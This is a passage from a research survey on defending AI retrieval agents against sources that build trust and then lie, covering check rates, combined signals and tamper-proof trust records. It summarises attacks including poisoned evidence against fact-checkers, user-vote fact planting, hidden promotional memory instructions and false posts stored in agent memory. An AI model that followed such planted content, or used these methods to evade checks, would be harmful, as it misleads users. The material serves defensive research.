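Any suspicion above about 19% that the source has a new owner takes its score below the 0.9 threshold. But the score recovers too quickly. By Bayes' rule, one true claim would raise it to 0.94, because true claims are more likely from the old owner. A buyer who planned to lie would tell some truths first. For important questions, it is safer to use only a separate record that starts on the date of the suspected change.

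Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Steven Tadelis in which an owner who can privately sell a name stays honest until the end, because lying would lower its price. But if agents reset trust after every sale, an owner who is about to leave has less reason to stay honest. I still expect resetting to be better for high-stakes questions, where the harm from a buyer's first lie can outweigh the benefit of the seller's good conduct, but this depends on how often owners sell to manipulators.

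Registration records will not show that an account has been hacked or that the people doing the work have gradually changed. For example, Jia Tan gained control over XZ Utils while its long-standing maintainer was still involved.

### A separate record for each topic

Even with a single honest owner, an agent has to decide which claims belong in the same record. Simone and colleagues assume that all the ratings they add up have the same "trust purpose", because otherwise the total would mean little. Ratings of sports scores and medical advice don't have the same purpose. Anyone can copy last night's results from hundreds of sites, so 200 correct scores are poor evidence that a source understands drug doses, or that it would report them honestly if it sold the drug.

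Separate records take longer to build. If the 200 truths are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic gets ten truths and a score of 0.92. If they are spread over 50 topics, each gets four and a score of 0.83, which is too low for the agent to rely on the source for anything. An agent that kept records for five authors on each of 20 topics would need 800 confirmed claims to bring all 100 records to 0.9.

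One compromise is to carry a little credit from one topic to another. If each correct sports result counts as a hundredth of a medical truth, 200 of them give the source a starting score of 0.75 on medicine. A manipulator could still abuse this by reporting 800 results, which would raise the score to 0.9, so the agent also needs to cap the credit carried over, for instance at two medical truths.

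Someone who lies about one subject, however, may well lie about another. But an agent often can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. If it counted truths only within their topic but errors in every topic, an honest newspaper with 200 claims over 20 topics and an error rate of 5% would score about 0.49 on each topic. Only errors that look deliberate should carry over to other topics, such as false claims that help the publisher sell something.

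When a source has too short a record on a narrow topic, an agent can use its record on a broader one. MagMell compares researchers within their own field if at least 50 researchers in that field have the relevant data, and otherwise uses a wider field. For a question about cardiology, an agent could similarly use a source's record on cardiology if it is long enough and its record on medicine otherwise, but not its record on sport. The agent should choose the topic from the user's question before it reads any page, so that a seller can't pass off advice about a supplement as sports news.

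### Combining signals that are hard to fake together

No single unit or record is safe from manipulation on its own. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes to rate each participant on several signals that are hard to fake for different reasons. Depending on the signal, faking it requires many identities, a lot of human time, reputation put at stake, years of consistent behaviour, or support from separate communities. The rating is the lowest of the signals, so a manipulator who raises only some of them gains nothing. The idea comes from HIV treatment, which combines drugs so that a virus resistant to one is still vulnerable to the others.

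Suppose an account scores 0.6 on each of three signals, and a network of fake accounts raises one of those scores to 0.9. The average rises to 0.7, but the minimum stays at 0.6.

The paper proves when this works, in a model where the effects of each trick add up. Let $s_j^0$ be an attacker's signals without any tricks and $s_j$ the signals with them. Suppose there is some set of weights $w_j$, adding up to 1, under which no trick raises the weighted average by more than it costs. Then

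$$\min_j s_j \;\le\; \sum_j w_j s_j \;\le\; \sum_j w_j s_j^0 + \text{cost} \;\le\; \max_j s_j^0 + \text{cost}.$$

After subtracting the cost of its tricks, the attacker can't end up with more than its best honest signal. The weights must exist, but the designer doesn't need to know them. If they don't exist, some mixture of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and taking the minimum offers no protection.

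The simulations compare ways of combining the signals. This table shows how many percentile points a new researcher with one strong paper gains or loses by cheating, before counting the cost:

| Attack | Lowest signal | Average of signals | Recognition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 computer-generated papers | +3 | −10 | +3 |
| 50 computer-generated papers | −61 | −2 | +18 |
| 100 endorsements from fake accounts | −62 | +34 | +33 |
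| 100 endorsements from colluding researchers | −62 | −12 | +38 |

Small attacks can still benefit the attacker under the minimum, but large ones backfire because they leave traces. Fake accounts, for example, lower the typical trustworthiness of the people who endorse the researcher.

The minimum also ranks honest researchers less accurately. Its correlation with their true quality was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the average. About 5% of honest accounts lost at least ten percentile points because something about them looked suspicious, and unusual but legitimate behaviour made this nearly three times as likely. The geometric mean made every attack in these tests unprofitable and ranked honest researchers more accurately than the minimum did (a correlation of 0.57), so the paper doesn't conclude that the minimum is the best rule.

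All of this evidence comes from synthetic data, and nobody has built the system. The attack tests covered floods of papers, fake accounts and collusion, but not a participant who earns a reputation and then exploits it, or one who buys an established identity. The paper predicts that buying an identity instead of creating a new one would improve four of its ten measures and worsen only one, which compares recent behaviour with past behaviour. Even that measure might not worsen if the buyer behaved like the previous owner until a question worth manipulating came up.

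## Which claims should the agent check, and how often?

An agent should check a claim more often the more harm it would do if false, and it should choose its checks at random so that no source can predict them. Nearly every defence described so far needs feedback, and an agent that waits for feedback will get little, so it must seek feedback out. Each check takes time or money. Research on how to allocate a limited number of checks comes mostly from economics and online learning, with little from work on retrieval agents.

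### Where feedback comes from

| Feedback | Delay | Cost | How easily a manipulator can interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, such as redoing a sum or running code | Seconds | Low | Hard, if the inputs come from elsewhere |
| Primary documents, such as a law or an official drug label | Minutes | Low to moderate | Hard in an official archive, easy with copies |
| Later events, such as a match result | Days to years | Low | Hard for public events |
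| Outcomes of the agent's actions | Minutes to months | High, because a false claim has already done its harm | Moderate, because a bad outcome can have many causes |
| Review by an expert | Hours to weeks | High | Hard, if the expert is independent |
| Users' ratings | Minutes to days | Low | Easy |
| Agreement among websites | Seconds | Low | Easy for someone with many websites |

These ratings are rough judgements because nobody appears to have compared the kinds of feedback for retrieval agents. There is some evidence on how manipulators could corrupt two of them. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checkers that split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. The attacker plants false evidence that answers the smaller questions. Its success rate against two such systems was 8.9% to 21.2% higher than that of the PoisonedRAG attack. An agent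 that checks a claim by searching the open web again may therefore find more of the manipulator's pages.

Users' ratings are even weaker. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes on the answers, could plant invented facts in a language model that learns from feedback. That attack changed the model itself, but a trust score built on users' votes would have a similar weakness.

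If the agent mostly checks claims that are easy to check, sources also have a reason to make their claims harder to check. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models an organisation that decides how often to inspect its contractors. If some contractors cost more to inspect than others, the best plan can leave the expensive ones uninspected, so a contractor may gain by making inspection harder. A website could do this by citing documents behind a paywall or by making claims too vague to test. The agent can remove this incentive by giving less influence to claims it can't practically check.

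### How much random checks catch

If the agent checks each claim with probability $q$ and its checks are always accurate, the chance that $n$ lies all go unnoticed is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of claims checked | One lie passes | 14 lies all pass | Average number of lies up to the first one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 87% | 100 |
| 5% | 95% | 49% | 20 |
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | less than 0.01% | 2 |

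Checking 5% of claims will eventually expose a habitual liar, but it is almost useless against a source that lies once.

### Why checks must rise with stakes and influence

Rearranging the cash-in condition gives the check rate needed to deter a lie. $G$ is again the stakes multiplied by the source's influence, and $V$ is what the source would lose if the agent exposed it. When the agent checks only after relying on a claim, the source keeps $G$ even if the agent catches the lie, so the agent needs

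$$q \ge \frac{G}{V}.$$

If the agent checks before relying on the claim, a lie that it catches gains the source nothing, and the condition becomes

$$q \ge \frac{G}{G+V}.$$

The next table uses $V = 50$, the value of continued trust in the earlier example of a source that waits for an important question.

| Stakes × influence | Rate needed if the agent checks afterwards | Rate needed if it checks first |
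|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 40 | 80% | 44% |
| 100 | No rate is enough | 67% |
| 1,000 | No rate is enough | 95% |

How often the agent needs to check a source depends as much on the source's influence as on the stakes. If the agent limits a source's influence to 10% on a question with stakes of 100, the checking rate it needs falls from 67% to 17%. Because a higher trust score usually brings more influence, the agent should check a trusted source more often than a less trusted one when the stakes are the same. Most of the models in Chen's escape games checked trusted sources less.

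Deterrence is limited against a purely hostile source, though, because its $V$ consists of what it expects to gain from future lies, and good checks reduce those gains. If the checks stopped every lie, $V$ would be zero, and no checking rate below 100% would deter the source.

The second formula is still useful against that source. The agent can replace $V$ with $H$, the most harm it is willing to risk from one source, and drop a source the first time it catches a lie. The expected harm from any lie is then $(1-q)G$, which the formula makes equal to $qH$, or $H$ times the chance that the check exposes the source. The agent can expose a source only once, so these chances add up to at most 1 over all the source's lies, and the total expected harm is at most $H$. This limit holds whatever the source does and however long it has waited. If the agent drops a source only at the third error it catches,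 to allow for honest mistakes, the limit is $3H$.

Basing checks on stakes can also require fewer checks than a flat rate. Suppose again that 99 questions in 100 have stakes of 1 and the other has stakes of 100. With full influence and $H = 50$, the agent makes about 2.6 checks per 100 questions. A flat rate of 5% requires five, yet a source that lied only on the questions with stakes of 100 would do 1,900 units of harm on average before the agent caught it.

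The limit holds only on average, and only if checks are accurate and finish before the agent answers. A lie with stakes of 1,000 would still pass about 5% of the time, so the agent should always check claims that could do irreparable harm. When it can't check such a claim, it can ask a person. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a similar rule for agents' actions. The system acts alone if trust exceeds the risk by a wide enough margin, asks the user if the margin is narrow, and otherwise refuses.

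### Keeping checks unpredictable

These calculations assume that a source can't tell which claims the agent will check. A randomised trial in Chilean fish markets shows what can happen when checks are predictable. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with Chile's fisheries agency to enforce an annual September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at random, while undercover shoppers tried to buy hake.

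Predictable visits by inspectors weren't effective, because vendors hid the fish or put it on ice and said it was from August. Unpredictable, less frequent visits cut sales substantially. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster. Manipulators might likewise learn the routine of a retrieval agent that always checks in the same way, so the agent probably needs to vary its methods as well as its timing.

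In American nursing homes, the effect of timing alone was smaller. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes made less effort after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as 12% more inspections would.

Economic theory favours random inspections only in some cases. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, show that random inspections at a constant rate are best when the main aim is to motivate a firm, and scheduled reviews when the main aim is to learn about it. If both matter, the inspector should wait a fixed time after each inspection and then may inspect at random. The wait makes sense in their model because a firm's quality tends to persist. But a website can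 publish a lie minutes after passing a check, so a retrieval agent shouldn't wait. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, similarly find that random inspections are best when the inspected work mainly prevents breakdowns.

An agent can still add checks when something changes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns reviews of AI developers, suggests combining scheduled reviews, reviews after important events and unannounced reviews. For a retrieval agent, an important event might be a website changing owners or making its first claim about a new subject.

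A source can know the check rate without doing much damage, as long as it can't predict which pages will be checked. The agent should save a copy of each page, then let a separate program decide at random whether to check it. The source then can't use text on the page to talk the model out of the check, or cover up a lie by editing the page later.

### Using agreement alongside checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that rewarding agreement can make things worse, even though it seems like a way to get more out of a few checks. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. For unchecked grades, a student receives either a fixed reward or a reward for agreeing with other students.

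One might expect the reward for agreement to reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, it never does so for any of the general-purpose agreement methods they knew of. Students can agree without reading the essays, for instance by grading on length, so the checks have to overcome the attraction of easy agreement as well as the effort of careful grading. With a fixed reward, they only have to outweigh the effort:

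$$p = \frac{\text{cost of grading carefully}}{\text{extra reward for a careful grade when checked}}.$$

If careful grading takes a student 1 point's worth of effort and earns 20 more points than careless grading when checked, checking 5% of grades is enough to offset that effort.

The lesson probably carries over to retrieval agents, even though these students are lazy rather than hostile and an agent rewards its sources with influence. If the agent raises trust scores whenever sources agree on unchecked claims, it rewards collusion. Leaving unchecked claims out of the score corresponds to the fixed reward.

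Disagreement can help the agent choose what to check. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, study yes-or-no questions on which several sources give answers. If sources with a share $x$ of the total weight say yes, the agent should check with a probability of roughly

$$4x(1-x).$$

The rule always checks the answer when the split is even, but checks only 36% of the time when the split is 90 to 10, and 4% when it is 99 to 1. With a small adjustment, it keeps the same worst-case limit on expected regret as checking every answer. If one source is clearly the best, the number of checks grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions.

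A patient manipulator could evade this rule. The check rate falls almost to zero when only one source answers a question, because there is no disagreement, or when the manipulator has earned nearly all the weight. The regret guarantee still holds because it treats every error as equally serious, which a retrieval agent can't safely do. The agent should calculate both this rate and the stakes-based rate, and use the higher one.

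Online learning also gives a reason to check before answering. When an algorithm checks a fixed share of its answers only afterwards, its worst-case regret keeps growing with the number of questions. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) lets the algorithm learn the best choice in advance on $k$ of $T$ questions, selected at random. With $n$ options to choose from, the regret is then at most of order

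$$\frac{T^2 \log n}{k^2}.$$

For checks on 5% of questions, this is about $400 \log n$, ignoring constant factors, however many questions the agent answers.

### Spreading a little feedback across many documents

Expert review is hard to manipulate but expensive. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tries to make a few human labels go further with a system called TrustPropRAG:

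1. The system links documents from the same source. It also links documents that support or contradict each other, according to a small language model.
2. People label some of the documents as reliable or unreliable.
3. The system gives every document a trust score from 0 to 1, which it uses along with relevance to rank search results.
4. The language model sees the scores and an instruction to rely more on documents with higher ones.

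To find the scores $\tau$, the system minimises

$$\sum_{\text{supporting}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{contradicting}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2 + \lambda\sum_{\text{labelled}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the system's confidence in a link and $y_i$ is close to 1 for a reliable label and 0 for an unreliable one. The first sum, which includes the same-source links, pulls linked documents towards the same score. The second pushes contradictory documents apart, and the third ties the scores to the human labels.

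The researchers tested TrustPropRAG on 300 questions from each of three datasets and planted false documents for half of the questions. With simulated labels on 30% of the documents, factual documents made up 77% to 96% of the top five results, compared with 38% to 57% under ordinary retrieval. TrustPropRAG answered 3 to 11 percentage points more questions correctly than the best competing method, although the competing methods used no human labels.

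A further test separated the value of the labels from the value of spreading them to other documents. With ordinary retrieval, 31% of answers were correct. Using the labels only for the labelled documents raised this to 36%. Spreading them through support and contradiction links raised it to 44%, and adding same-source links brought it to 49%.

Labeling 10% of the documents improved the system sharply, and each additional label helped less. Even when 40% of the labels were wrong, the system did better than with no labels. However, those errors were random, and a manipulator would choose which labels to falsify.

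The same-source links are a bigger problem for detecting build-then-exploit attacks. In two of the datasets, each simulated source published either only factual documents or only false ones, so its earlier documents always showed whether to trust the next one. Suppose instead that a source has 200 pages labelled reliable and publishes one lie, which a person labels unreliable. If every link has full weight and $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, the formula gives the lie a score of 200/202, or 0.99. An unlabelled honest page that contradicts the lie gets 0.01. An agent that expects patient manipulators should leave out the same-source links, or at least let a direct label override them.

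### Trust while feedback is pending

Slow feedback is much more dangerous when someone is exploiting the delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds to regret when outcomes follow a steady random pattern but multiplies it when an adversary chooses them. An agent can therefore wait for feedback on honest sources, but it has to limit how much harm a manipulator could do before the feedback arrives.

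One way is to keep trust provisional. The agent gives no credit for claims that await a check, and when it decides whether to rely on the source again, it counts them as though they were wrong:

$$\text{provisional score} = \frac{\text{right}+1}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}+\text{pending}+2}.$$

A source with 200 confirmed truths can then have at most 21 claims pending, because a 22nd would take it below the 0.9 threshold. It could therefore tell at most 21 lies before the agent learned of the first, compared with about 280 in the earlier example of reputation lag, with 20 questions a day and feedback after 14 days.

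This protection also limits how much the agent can use honest sources. The agent could use this source for only 21 answers every 14 days, and the source would need 2,528 confirmed truths before the agent could ask it 20 questions a day. Faster checks would relax the limit, so the agent may do better to use its budget to check useful sources' claims sooner than to check more of them.

When the agent checks claims at random, most claims are never checked. The agent can keep a whole batch pending until it has checked a random sample. If it finds no false claims in the sample, it removes the rest of the batch from the pending count but doesn't record those claims as true. The sample may have missed a few lies, and giving the source credit for them would help it tell more.

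### Protecting the trust record

Many AI assistants keep notes between conversations, and outside text can end up in them. A manipulator can use this to add a good record that it hasn't earned. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 real companies to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories. The instructions, which the companies hid behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, typically told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant.

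False information can get into an agent's memory without a hidden instruction. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that read outside sources in the background, in the same session as their conversations with the user. The agents saw a false post that other accounts seemed to support. When the user later asked them to save what they had learned, they stored the false content in 27% to 91% of cases, depending on how explicit the request was. After the most explicit request, the stored content misled the agents in 76% of later sessions, or 42% if they could search the web.

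When only one post in 20 was false, agents given the same request stored the false information in 29% of cases and were misled in 18%. They stored nothing false when the user didn't ask them to save anything. The experiments used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a January 2026 version of the agent software. They tested false facts, but a trust score in the same notes would be exposed in the same way.

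In the safest design, the language model can read the scores but can't change them. A separate program records each claim, the exact web address it came from, and the result and date of any check, then calculates the scores from these records. A page then can't raise its score by describing itself as trustworthy. If someone discovers a faulty check, the program can remove that entry and recalculate.

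*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a related design that stores an agent's beliefs in a structured record, along with the evidence for them and the reliability of their sources. A gate blocks changes that have too little evidence. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memory, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time. With the gate, no attack succeeded, and the agents could still use every safe tool. The tests didn't include forged trust scores, and a language model still proposes the changes that the gate checks.

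Even a log that the model can't edit will contain errors if a manipulator can fool the checker. If the checker is a language model, the agent should give it only the claim, without the source's page or arguments, and accept only "true", "false" or "unknown" in reply. The checker will still have to read other pages, and the manipulator may have written some of them. For high-stakes claims, the checker should use official archives or calculations where it can, rather than searching the open web.
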